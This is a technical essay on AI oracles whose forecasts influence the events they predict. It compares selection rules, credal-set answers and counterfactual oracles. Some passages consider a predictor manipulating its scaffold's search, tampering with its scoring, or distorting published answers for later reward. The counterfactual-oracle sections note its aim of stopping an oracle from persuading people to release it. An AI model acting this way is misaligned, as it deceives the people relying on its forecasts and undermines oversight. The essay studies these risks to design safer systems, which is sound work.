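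This removes a motive for misreporting but provides little evidence about real founders. Investors in a toy example have no money at stake, and real investors may come to trust the oracle more or less over time. Data from real use don't provide that evidence either. If the scaffold keeps announcing 0.9, future datasets will contain many founders who heard 0.9 and none who heard 0.4. More data would then make the predictor more accurate where it was already right, without correcting its error.

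Having the scaffold occasionally ignore its rule and announce a random number would fill the gap. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on using forecasts to choose actions, credits Othman and Sandholm with a 2010 impossibility result about using conditional forecasts ("if you do this, that will follow") to take the best action. It credits Chen and colleagues with a way to obtain accurate conditional forecasts, in which the decision-maker must be willing to choose at random, giving every action some chance. For a scaffold, the actions are the possible announcements, so any false answer might be caught if the scaffold might announce any number.

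The scaffold has to record the predictor's answers before it makes the draw. Otherwise, the predictor could be honest only about the number that is going to be tested.

Random announcements require many cases, though. In the example, the predictor estimates a 0.5 chance if 0.4 is announced, but the true chance is 0.308. About fifty founders would have to hear 0.4 before the gap was three times its standard error. If the scaffold randomised one announcement in a hundred and spread these evenly over ten possible values, it would need around 50,000 founders to get fifty at 0.4. The founders would also all have to react in much the same way. A question about one particular bank this year has no comparable set of cases, and pooling the bank with others relies on a model of how banks resemble each other.

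Random announcements can harm the people who receive them. Announcing 0.4 to the founder lowers her chance of success from 0.4 to 0.31, so the forecast she receives is wrong by nine percentage points. Announcing a 0.9 chance of a bank run as an experiment could close the bank. Operators would probably randomise only when little was at stake, and a predictor could be accurate on those questions but wrong on the important ones. Readers who know that some announcements are random may also trust all of them less, which changes the curve that the operators are trying to measure.

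*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a different remedy, having several predictors compete in a zero-sum contest. A scaffold could use a simple version of this by comparing the curves from separately trained predictors and releasing nothing where they disagree. This would catch a predictor with an unusual goal or error, but not an error that all the predictors had learned from the same thin data about middling forecasts.

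### Paths too long to follow

Suppose now that the predictor's curve is correct. The rule is to follow a homotopy from a given start and announce the forecast at the end of the path. An auditor needs only one evaluation to check that an announced number is self-consistent, by asking the predictor what would follow if the scaffold announced that number and comparing the answer with it. Checking that the number lies at the end of the prescribed path can be far harder.

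Goldberg and colleagues prove that following a prescribed homotopy to its end is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is complete for the class if every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so a fast method for one complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

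Their proof starts from a puzzle. Imagine a building with an enormous number of rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out, so that the rooms form separate corridors and loops. For any room, one short program names the next room and another names the previous one. You start in a room that has only a door out and must find the other end of its corridor.

Anyone can check that a room is a dead end by running the two programs once, but the building has many dead ends, and nothing in a room shows which corridor it belongs to. Goldberg and colleagues write that a correct answer has "no obvious concise certificate", meaning no obvious short proof that someone could check quickly. The obvious method is to walk the corridor. If each room's number has 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ rooms, and a computer that visited a billion a second could need 40 trillion years. It would need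 hardly any memory, because it only has to store the number of its current room. Goldberg and colleagues show how to build a reaction function whose homotopy path traces such a corridor, with the self-consistent forecasts as the dead ends.

The founder's question involves a single probability and a known curve, so the path runs in one direction to the nearest solution. The proof, by contrast, requires three quantities that each depend on the other two, and the difficulty grows with the number of digits required. At 7 binary digits each, three probabilities have only about two million combinations, which a computer could list. But at the same precision, the twenty banks would have 2¹⁴⁰ combinations if they all affected one another.

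The theorem also concerns the worst case, and most reaction functions that arise in practice may have short, simple paths. However, the scaffold gets the function from the predictor, which could supply a bad case deliberately if it has a goal, or by accident if it is inaccurate.

Operators with a long path and a deadline will look for shortcuts, and each shortcut can return some discretion to the predictor. They might take larger steps, which can move the search from one path to another. They might ask the predictor to guess where the path ends and then check that the guess is self-consistent. This is fast and the check is easy to pass, but it lets the predictor choose the forecast. They might set a time limit and release nothing if the search exceeds it. That is safer, but a predictor that can make a search run too long can choose between the prescribed forecast and no forecast, which for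 the founder is a choice between a 10% and a 40% chance of success.

An auditor can repeat the whole search, but that takes as much computation as the original. It takes less to have the scaffold log every point on the path and then spot-check the log. Suppose a log has a million points, each within 0.001 of the next, but at one place the search jumped to another path half a unit away and someone filled the gap with about 500 invented points. An auditor who tests 1,000 points at random has a 39% chance of hitting an invented one. Testing 6,000 points raises the chance to about 95% and is still far less work than a million evaluations. The method fails if two paths run so close together that a jump between them fits within the tolerance, and it is impractical for a search of 10³⁰ points because nobody can keep a log that long.

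Cryptographers have also developed ways for someone who runs a program to prove to others that it ran correctly, so they don't have to repeat the run. Such a proof could show that the scaffold followed its path to the end, but the scaffold would still have to complete the path first, and the proof wouldn't show that the predictor's answers were true.

For most questions, it is probably sensible to choose a rule that is easy to run and repeat, even if a more elaborate one has stronger theoretical support. Repeated substitution with a fixed limit on the number of rounds is such a rule for single probabilities. For large sets of linked forecasts, a rule that anyone can repeat may often have to end without giving a forecast.

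### What the rule leaves open

Even a short rule can be ambiguous. In "Start from the baseline", the baseline could mean the chance of success if nobody had asked the oracle, or the chance if someone asked and the oracle refused to answer. The two could differ because investors might take a refusal as a bad sign. Suppose the chance is 0.45 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. For the first founder, both baselines lead to 0.1. For the third founder, whose threshold is at 0.4, one leads to 0.9 and the other to 0.1.

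Whoever phrases the questions also has some control. "Will the firm succeed?" could refer to this year or the next five, and the two versions have different curves. The order of questions can also matter. If someone first asks whether the firm will raise money, the published answer might encourage investors enough to lift the baseline for success above 0.8, and the same rule would then report 0.9 instead of 0.1. A predictor that suggests questions or rewords unclear ones could therefore regain the influence that the rule took away.

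Requirement 5.19 leaves a larger gap. It lists acceptable criteria without ranking them, and in the founder's case those criteria can yield any of the three forecasts. It ensures that people can see how the scaffold chose without determining what it should choose. Bengio and colleagues present the requirement as sufficient for their analysis and leave it to future work to establish which requirements are necessary. They also exclude the safety of scaffolds that act as agents from their proof.

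Whoever writes a selection rule may have an interest in the outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes "performative power", a term that Hardt and colleagues introduced, and notes that firms with a lot of it can use predictive models to steer people towards outcomes that make the firms more money. A selection rule is a convenient way to use this power because every forecast it produces can be accurate. Suppose an investment fund runs the oracle and owns shares in the firms that ask about their prospects. In the population of founders described earlier, repeated substitution starting from 0.4 gives the higher forecast to 37.5% of them, while starting from 0.85 gives it to about 94%. The fund would only have to set the starting number in a public file, and could give encouraging entrepreneurs as its reason.

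Fixing the rule in advance doesn't prevent this, because the fund only needs to know what the curves usually look like and doesn't need to see any particular founder's candidates. Publishing the rule helps, since rivals and regulators can then calculate what a start of 0.85 does and complain about it. Requiring one rule to cover many kinds of question also helps, because a start of 0.85 that favours startups would also favour bank runs and epidemics, which the fund would find harder to defend. But a rule general enough to stop its writers from serving their own interests can't account for what matters in a particular case, such as the difference between a failed startup and a failed bank.

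Rules also need amending, and operators will want to do this after bad results. If they drop a rule because too many firms failed under it, they are selecting rules by their consequences. People may reasonably do that, as they do with laws. But the evidence for each amendment will come partly from the predictor. It will include the predictor's estimates of how many firms would have failed under the other rules, and nobody will have observed those failures.

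## Answering with a set so that nothing is left to choose

The rules in the previous section all pick one of the founder's three self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a credal set, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single number. A rule fixed in advance would determine the set. He objects only to the oracle picking a forecast, not to its influence, because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

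People may respond differently to a range than to any one number in it, so the predictor has to estimate more than the curve g. Let f(C) be the event's probability after the oracle announces the set C. If C contains a single number p, then f(C) is g(p). If C is empty, the oracle has told people nothing, so f(C) is the baseline.

For the founder, Heitzig assumes that people notice only the midpoint m of the announced range and its width w:

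f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

A wide range unsettles people and pulls the firm's chance back towards the baseline of 0.4. If the oracle announces everything from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.41. (Most of the other figures below are new calculations from this formula.)

### Which sets are self-consistent

The obvious requirement is that the announced set C should contain f(C), the real chance once C is announced. The range from 0.1 to 0.9 passes, since announcing it leads to a chance of 0.41. But {0.1} and {0.9} pass too. The only smaller set is the empty one, which fails because silence leads to a chance of 0.4 and the empty set doesn't contain it. An oracle told to report the smallest acceptable set would therefore still have to choose between {0.1} and {0.9}.

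Heitzig therefore uses a stronger condition:

C = { f(S) : S ⊆ C }.

To check C, we take each of its subsets, including the empty set and C itself, and work out the event's chance if the oracle announced only that subset. Together, these chances must make up exactly C. So if people ignore the answer, or act as if they had heard only one end of it, the chance is still in C.

The empty set is a subset of every set, and it leads to the baseline of 0.4, so any set that passes this test must contain 0.4. Neither {0.1} nor {0.9} does, so both fail.

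### Why there is a smallest one

If F(C) is the set of reactions to all the parts of C, the condition is F(C) = C, a fixed-point equation like g(p) = p but with sets in place of numbers. F preserves order, a useful property that g may lack. Enlarging C keeps all its existing parts and may add more, so it never removes anything from F(C), however people react.

In *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955), Tarski proved that every order-preserving map on a complete lattice has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which any group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Sets of probabilities form a complete lattice, with unions as least upper bounds and intersections as greatest lower bounds. Tarski and Bronisław Knaster had earlier proved the result for sets.

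A set is sealed if it contains the reaction to each of its parts. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 is sealed, so sealed sets exist. Let L be the set of numbers that belong to every sealed set. Any part of L is also part of every sealed set, so the reaction to it is in every sealed set and therefore in L, which makes L sealed. Every number in L is a reaction to one of L's parts, because removing all the numbers that weren't would leave a smaller sealed set. So F(L) = L, and L lies inside every other set that passes the test.

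If nobody reacts to the forecast, this smallest set contains only the baseline, and the oracle gives an ordinary single-number answer.

### Building the founder's answer

One can construct the smallest set by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly.

| Round | Members of the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400, 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.400, 0.308, 0.273, 0.227 |
| 4 | eleven numbers from 0.400 down to 0.170 |

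Announcing nothing gives 0.400, and announcing 0.400 gives 0.308. In the third round, announcing 0.308 alone gives 0.227, and announcing 0.308 and 0.400 together gives 0.273. Each round keeps the earlier numbers and adds those that result from announcing new combinations of them.

Heitzig ran this process on a fine grid. The resulting set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few scattered points up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline lies below the threshold at 0.8 and the process never moves the numbers across it.

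After any finite number of rounds, the set contains numbers close to 0.1 but not 0.1 itself. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which include every value that their members approach. If f is also continuous, the rounds converge to the smallest closed answer. Without continuity, their limit can fall just short of that answer, and the rounds have to continue from there. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) proves Tarski's theorem constructively, using sequences that continue after infinitely many steps in this way. An oracle that rounds its answers to two decimal places avoids the issue, because a growing set on a finite grid has to stop growing.

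Heitzig also gives an even-handed variant, which starts from the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast (here 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9) and builds up its answer from them. In the founder's case, the answer is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A range with scattered points attached is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He proves that the answer is then very simple under two conditions:

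- The curve g is continuous and never falls as the announced probability rises.
- Announcing a range never moves the chance outside the span of reactions to the single numbers in it, which he calls "no overshoot".

The answer is then the interval between the baseline and the forecast that repeated substitution reaches when it starts there. Suppose the current interval runs from 0.308 to 0.4. The reactions to its parts lie between g(0.308) = 0.227 and g(0.4) = 0.308, and silence adds the baseline, 0.4, so the next interval runs from 0.227 to 0.4. The upper end stays at the baseline while the lower end follows the ordinary search down to 0.1, and the predictor never has to answer a question about a range.

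The founder's example doesn't fully meet these conditions. Announcing any single number from 0.95 to 1 gives a chance between 0.933 and 0.950, but announcing that whole range gives 0.927, because the range's width moves the chance towards 0.4. This doesn't change her answer, because the search never gets near such high numbers and the interval rule still gives 0.10 to 0.40.

Heitzig blames overshoot for the scattered points in the unrestricted answer, but I doubt that's the cause. The largest number in that set is 0.4, and announcing 0.4 alone gives 0.308. Every other announcement drawn from the set gives less, so the set can't contain any points between 0.308 and 0.4. One of Heitzig's own examples meets both conditions, and its unrestricted answer is still a set of separate points.

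An interval from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast isn't always a self-consistent answer. Suppose the founder's baseline were 0.6. The nearest stable forecast would be 0.9, but announcing 0.6 would give 0.54, which is outside the interval. People who took the interval's lower end seriously could start a slide towards 0.1.

The interval rule can give a less precise answer than necessary even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose the earlier firm, whose chance of success is 0.525 + 0.25p after a forecast of p, has a baseline chance of 0.6 when the oracle says nothing. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.7, and an oracle could report it. Heitzig's rule reports 0.6 to 0.7 instead, because every answer must include the baseline. Dropping that requirement wouldn't help, since the construction would then have nothing to start from and the smallest set would be empty.

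### Choices that remain

If the predictor answers honestly, Heitzig's rule does remove its discretion. Given f and the family of allowed sets, there is exactly one smallest answer, and no starting point, step size or tie-break can change it. That is a clear improvement on a list of acceptable criteria that could justify any of the founder's three forecasts, and Heitzig offers his rule as a tie-break for the scaffold that Bengio and colleagues describe. (Their scaffold releases a single output, so it would have to change to release a set.)

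But the designers still choose the family of allowed sets, and they choose between the smallest answer and the even-handed one. The first choice makes no difference to the founder, since her investors notice only the ends of a range. The second makes a large difference:

| What the oracle announces | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The smallest answer, 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
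| The even-handed answer, 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

The smallest set almost halves the firm's chance compared with silence, while the even-handed set leaves it nearly unchanged. Heitzig calls the choice between them "a real modelling decision" and lists it among his open questions. He argues that both are neutral because a rule fixes each in advance. I think he is right about the predictor, but a designer who knew that most founders have low baselines could predict which variant would be better for them.

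The smallest answer also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the founder's curve g stays the same and people react to ranges without overshoot. A baseline of 0.79 then gives the range 0.10 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.90. Because the predictor estimates the baseline, a small error near the threshold, accidental or deliberate, can produce a range that doesn't overlap the correct one. The even-handed variant avoids this because any baseline between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same range. That range depends instead on which self-consistent forecasts the predictor's curve contains.

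The earlier curve 3p² − 2p³, with self-consistent forecasts at 0, ½ and 1 and a baseline of ½, is an extreme case. Reporting a set could avoid the unstable forecast of ½, but the smallest-set rule still reports it. The probability is ½ whether the predictor stays silent or announces ½, so the construction stops after one round with the single number ½. With a baseline of 0.49 the rule reports the interval from 0 to 0.49, and with 0.51 it reports 0.51 to 1. The even-handed variant reports 0 to 1 in all three cases, which favors neither outcome but gives the founder no information.

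Unless the no-overshoot condition holds, the predictor must also estimate reactions to ranges that nobody will announce, which worsens the problem of untested answers from the previous section. With two decimal places, there are 5,151 intervals to ask about, compared with 101 single numbers.

### Acting on a range

Someone who hears a range must still decide what to do. Suppose an investor would gain 2 if the firm succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, investing is worth 3p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above one third. If the oracle reports 0.10 to 0.40, investing is worth somewhere between −0.7 and +0.2, so the range doesn't determine whether to invest.

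*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes the general problem of making decisions with a credal set. One option is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. Many pairs of options therefore can't be ranked, and the decision-maker has to supply a rule for choosing between them, such as averaging over the set or preparing for the worst case. An investor who always prepares for the worst would refuse to invest after either of the founder's two possible answers. One who used the midpoint would refuse after 0.10 to 0.40, where the investment looks worth −0.25, but invest after 0.10 to 0.90, where it looks worth +0.5.

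These rules affect the forecast, since f describes how people respond to a range. Heitzig's formula for the founder already assumes that people use the midpoint and grow uneasy as the range widens. The readers' habits can matter as much as the oracle's rule. If everyone acted on the lowest number instead of the midpoint, both answers would leave the firm with a 10% chance.

The oracle's answer also omits the number an investor would most like to know. Its estimate is that the firm's chance will be 0.22 after the oracle announces 0.10 to 0.40. But if it announced 0.22 instead, the chance would fall to about 0.17.

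Reporting sets also raises a difficulty for training. Earlier researchers proved that when a forecaster's beliefs are themselves a set, no scoring rule of the usual kind can make an honest report the uniquely best one. Singh and colleagues recover this result, then get around it by having the decision-maker tell the forecaster how likely they are to use each rule for resolving ambiguity. Heitzig's design doesn't need this, because developers score only the predictor's single probabilities, not the set.

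### The cost of finding the smallest answer

Finding the least fixed point can be much harder than finding just any one. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, studied order-preserving maps on a grid. On a one-dimensional grid with N points, binary search finds some fixed point in about log₂ N evaluations of the map, but finding the least one can take a number of evaluations proportional to N.

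Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in the map. Each number below the top of the grid represents one assignment of true or false to the puzzle's variables. The map sends a number to itself if its assignment solves the puzzle, and to the next number up if not. The top maps to itself. The least fixed point is therefore the first solution, or the top of the grid if the puzzle has none. Finding it is NP-hard, because a fast method for doing so would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

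The result applies to Heitzig's intervals. If the baseline is at the bottom of the grid and people react without overshoot, his answer runs from the bottom to the least fixed point, so computing it exactly would solve the puzzle. But a puzzle with 30 variables needs a grid of about a billion values, or nine decimal places. At two decimal places, repeated substitution needs at most about a hundred questions, which is feasible for the founder's oracle, though binary search needs only about seven.

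With many linked forecasts, even finding an arbitrary fixed point becomes hard. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, give a method for k quantities with n values each that needs on the order of 5ᵏ(log n)^⌈log k⌉ queries, and prove that no method can keep the number polynomial in k and log n. This lower bound applies when the solver can only query the map's values. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, show that even a solver that can read the program computing the map has no polynomial-time algorithm, unless certain cryptographic assumptions fail.

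Performative prediction has a similar barrier, even though it has no rule about smallest answers. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, once people's reactions are slightly too strong to guarantee that repeated retraining converges. So difficulty at large scale isn't an objection specific to Heitzig's rule.

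Requiring the least fixed point of an order-preserving map, rather than accepting any fixed point, adds little computation at ordinary precision. For twenty quantities with a hundred values each, iterating from the bottom reaches the least fixed point within about 2,000 steps. By comparison, the guarantee for finding any fixed point includes a factor of 5²⁰, which alone is about 95 trillion.

The amount of computation within each step is a more serious problem for Heitzig's construction, because calculating F requires the reactions to all the parts of the current answer. If the oracle gives each of twenty linked banks an interval with two-decimal ends, there are up to about 10⁷⁴ combinations of smaller intervals to consider. His more general version allows linked answers to take the shape of any polytope from a fixed family. It always finishes too, but for just three probabilities and a guaranteed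 error of 0.01, the family has about 5.8 billion possible directions for its faces.

A no-overshoot condition for linked forecasts would greatly reduce this. If raising any forecast never lowered any bank's chance of a run, each step would need only the reactions to the lowest and highest combinations of forecasts. But depositors may not behave that way. Someone who hears that the chance of a run is "between 10% and 60%" might be more alarmed than someone who hears either number alone.

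## Counterfactual oracles and what their scoring leaves open

Heitzig's proposal answers the founder's question with more than a single number. An older proposal by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the counterfactual oracle, gives a single number but instead estimates what would happen if nobody read its answer. On a few random occasions nobody reads it, so the operators can check the estimate against what happens.

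### How the design works

Suppose the operators hide one answer in a hundred. The founder asks for her firm's chance of success, the oracle computes a number, and a random draw determines whether the operators hide it.

- If the draw hides the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system stores the number, waits to learn whether the firm succeeds, and scores the forecast.
- Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the founder and her investors read the number.

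Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding an erasure event and write the reward as

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is what actually happens, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if not. Only hidden answers can earn anything, so the best answer is the chance of success given that the answer is hidden. The answer can't change that chance, because nobody reads it.

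The purpose of this design is to stop an oracle from persuading someone to release it from confinement. A message that does so earns nothing, because the reward is already zero when the person reads it. A self-fulfilling forecast earns nothing for the same reason.

A counterfactual oracle can only be asked questions whose outcomes the scoring system can measure. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they have to try the treatment when the draw hides the answer, so that there is a result to score the answer against.

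### Why the solver stops mattering

When the draw hides the founder's forecast, her firm succeeds with probability 0.4 whatever number the oracle computed. Her reaction function is flat, so the equation g(p) = p becomes 0.4 = p, and the solvers that disagreed about her original curve now agree:

- Repeated substitution reaches 0.4 in one round from any starting point.
- Newton's method also takes one step, because the slope of g is zero and the new trial forecast is p + (0.4 − p) = 0.4.
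- The homotopy path is p = (1 − t)s + 0.4t, which runs in a straight line from the start s to 0.4.

The stopping rule also matters much less, since a program that accepts errors of up to 0.001 can be wrong by at most 0.001.

The scoring rule no longer favours a particular future either. Under every strictly proper rule, including the earlier one with a bonus for success, a hidden forecast of 0.4 has the best expected score. With the logarithmic score, it earns −0.673 on average, compared with −1.424 for a hidden forecast of 0.9.

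This oracle also passes the swap test. If we swap success and failure in the futures that follow when people read the answer, and leave the hidden occasions unchanged, the best-scoring answer is still 0.4. An oracle that only maximises this reward therefore has no preference among the futures its published answers bring about.

### The design as ordinary machine learning

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the oracle as an agent that maximises reward. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, restates the design as standard machine learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a program learns to match correct answers that someone else supplies. Here the operators may look at the question, but they obtain the correct answer without letting the oracle's answer influence it. The program keeps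 learning while people use it, training on a random selection of the questions.

The draw comes after the oracle has answered. Wei Dai quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who says this timing matters because, if the learner can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the questions it trains on and the questions people use it for. Developers who train a model on old data and then release it don't have this guarantee.

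The guarantee leaves the operators with less data, because only hidden answers are scored. If they hide one answer in a hundred, they need about 5,000 questions to get fifty scored forecasts, and fifty users get no answer.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, removes the reward as well. A predictor receives a history of observations and forecasts the next one. Whenever the draw hides a forecast, the history gains a special mark, e. The predictor always makes the forecast that would be best if e had just appeared. The design requires that

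P(next observation | history, e, p) = P(next observation | history, e, p′)

for any two forecasts p and p′, so that no information about a hidden forecast leaks out. Armstrong points out that this forecast is easier to interpret than a self-consistent one, because its definition contains no loop.

He also suggests comparing the forecasts made with and without the mark to see how far a prediction could manipulate events. In the founder's case, this comparison brings back the selection problem. The forecast with the mark is 0.4, but the forecast without it could be 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the search, so the gap could be 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. The gap can be zero even when forecasts strongly influence events. For example, on the curve 3p² − 2p³ with a baseline of ½, both forecasts could be ½, although announcing 0.9 would raise the chance to 0.97.

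### When someone will read the answer

The operators score only hidden answers, so predictors that differ only in the answers people read get the same score. Three predictors could all earn a perfect record on the founder's question:

| Predictor | Answer if hidden | Answer if read |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Forecasts what will really happen | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 |
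| Favours the firm's success when it can | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Rubi and Johannes analyse this problem in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, mostly for a predictor trained on historical records in which its own answers never affected the outcome. Such a predictor might learn to forecast the real world, or a world in which it gives no answer. It might also learn to forecast a world that contains an oracle, without recognising that oracle as itself.

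They do see some reason to expect honest reports. A predictor could report its estimate, or it could work out which report would earn the best expected score and give that instead. Both policies give the same reports throughout training, but the second takes an extra calculation, so training may favour plain reporting because it is simpler. A predictor that plainly reports what will happen after its answer is read has no preference between 0.1 and 0.9, but it still needs some way to choose between them.

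The random draw removes much of this worry. A predictor can give 0.4 when its forecast will be hidden and 0.9 when it will be read only if it can predict which will happen. If the draw comes after the forecast, from a source the predictor can't predict, a predictor that gives readers 0.9 must also give 0.9 when the forecast is hidden. It then loses about 0.75 nats per scored forecast, and training corrects it.

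This works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. Suppose a predictor reports 0.9 for only one founder in 10,000. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the operators score an average of one such forecast per million questions, and there is a 99% chance that someone reads one before any is scored. That may be tolerable for startups, but not if a single bad answer could do irreversible damage.

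Bengio and colleagues credit earlier work on counterfactual disconnection as an inspiration, but their fixed dataset contains no hidden answers from real use, so Christiano's guarantee doesn't apply. But their predictor doesn't have to estimate whether anyone will read an answer, because the scaffold's questions specify the announcement.

### Oracles that influence one another

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people can read another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind both ask counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as though nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's.

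A new calculation shows what this does to the founder. Suppose two developers each forecast her chances, and each independently hides one answer in a thousand. When one developer's draw hides the answer, investors almost always read the other developer's forecast, b. The firm's chance is then

0.999 × g(b) + 0.001 × 0.4.

Both oracles can be right on their scored occasions only if each forecasts the chance that the other's forecast produces. Because g is increasing, the two forecasts must then be equal, at about 0.10, 0.80 or 0.90. Neither oracle can affect its own score, but together they face nearly the same choice as an oracle whose answers everyone reads. If they start at 0.4 and take turns retraining on the outcomes, the process is repeated substitution, and they end near 0.10.

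Hiding answers more often doesn't restore the baseline. When one answer in fifty is hidden, the two higher solutions disappear, but the pair still settles at about 0.11. The developers could solve the problem by sharing one random draw that hides both answers together, since the firm's chance is then 0.4. Rival companies would have to agree to this and include every oracle that investors follow.

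A single developer can create the same loop. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after the draw hides the first oracle's answer. If the backup oracle outputs 0.4 and investors read it, the firm's chance falls to 0.308. A first oracle that predicts this effect will output 0.308. With another backup in the chain, its answer becomes 0.227, and each further backup repeats the substitution once more. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to break the rule, because people who want an answer will ask again in different words.

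### Text answers and near-ties

Text usually has no single best answer, unlike a probability under a proper scoring rule. In 2019, Armstrong's post *Contest* offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. One entrant suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum if nobody saw the oracle's answer, and scoring the answer by its similarity to the real posts. Another suggested that the user promise to write a useful message to their past self a week later if the draw hid the answer, and ask the oracle to predict that message.

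Suppose the founder asks for the memo that her adviser would write next week without the oracle's help. There are 1,000 equally likely memos, and the scoring system checks for an exact match. Each memo has the same expected score, so the oracle can report any of them without lowering that score. Some recommend expanding and others recommend cutting costs. The choice has no effect when the memo is hidden, but it may determine what happens to the firm when the founder reads it. The selection problem therefore arises again, even though no memo needs to be self-fulfilling.

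A scoring system that gives partial credit for similar text would break many of these ties. It would also favour memos that resemble many likely ones, so the advice might be bland. If a trained network judged similarity, the oracle might find text that the network wrongly rates as similar. The entrant who proposed forecasting posts admitted this risk.

Near-ties are also a problem for short answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to score an oracle that names the likeliest of several outcomes and gives its probability. In one version of their rule, an honest answer with probability o has an expected score of o². Suppose company A has a 34% chance of buying the founder's firm and company B has a 33% chance. Naming A earns 0.1156 on average and naming B earns 0.1089. The operators would need about 18,000 scored answers for each name before this difference was twice its standard error. If one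 answer in a hundred is hidden and scored, that takes 1.8 million questions for each name. Training would therefore do little to discourage a habit of naming B, even if publishing B's name drove the other bidders away.

### Predictors that work out what their answers could do

A predictor trained only on hidden answers never observes a forecast that makes itself true. A capable one could still infer that such forecasts exist from the fact that investors read forecasts. But this gives it no reason to make one, because 0.4 still scores best. It would do so only if something else in the predictor favoured one future over another.

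Wei Dai thinks training could produce such a predictor and calls it misleading to describe the design simply as safe. Machine learning doesn't guarantee that a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. One system might try to match the correct answer, while another tries to lower the error that the scoring machine records. They behave identically until they get a chance to tamper with the machine. A system might also care about its future scores. Rubi and Johannes point out that even a counterfactual oracle could then distort the answers people read to get easier questions later.

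In the discussion of his post, Wei Dai argued that gradient descent should push against this, because a predictor that gives up some of its current score for later gains does worse on the current question. Another contributor replied that a system that looks ahead might be easier for training to find.

A useful distortion can lower a predictor's score only slightly. If the predictor tells the founder 0.5 instead of 0.4, it loses only 0.02 nats on hidden occasions. When she and her investors read the number, the distortion raises the firm's real chance from 31% to 42%. The operators could detect it by comparing the two numbers' scores on the same hidden outcomes, but they would need about 400 outcomes.

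### A forecast about a world without the forecast

Heitzig objects to asking a question with the premise "assuming I never learn this", because whoever asks it intends to read the answer, and reading it makes the premise false. If the event depends on what people believe, the answer describes the wrong world. In *Contest*, Armstrong concedes that a counterfactual oracle's answer may be "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

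Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this effect by training a small neural network on the toy market described earlier, which has 26 fictional companies that would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw a forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. In this market, publishing a company's no-forecast profit raises its real profit by 30%, so even a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts.

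The objection matters when readers treat the forecast as the chance they actually face. Suppose the investor gains 2 if the founder's firm succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. At the forecast chance of 0.4, investing looks worth +0.2. But publishing the forecast lowers the chance to 0.308, which makes investing worth about −0.08. The investor who relies on the forecast therefore makes a bad decision, even though 0.4 is the correct chance if nobody sees the forecast.

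If only one small investor reads the forecast and keeps it private, the chance stays close to 0.4 and the answer is useful. The objection also doesn't apply to events that forecasts can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather, because the outcome is the same whether the forecast is hidden or read.

People who ask for a warning want to know what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks wants self-defeating predictions. If the health ministry in the earlier example hears a warning of 0.9 and launches its vaccination campaign, the warning turns out to be a poor forecast, as the ministry hoped. An oracle limited to self-consistent forecasts could not have given the ministry any number.

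An oracle's comparison between options can also be useful to people who read it, even though it describes a world where the answer stays hidden. Armstrong suggests that funders commit to picking two research teams at random whenever the draw hides the answer, then judging after a year which performed better. They can ask the oracle which team would win most consistently. Funders who see the answer don't pick teams at random, but a team that does well in those comparisons would probably do well with their money too.

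### Whether a fixed selection rule still helps

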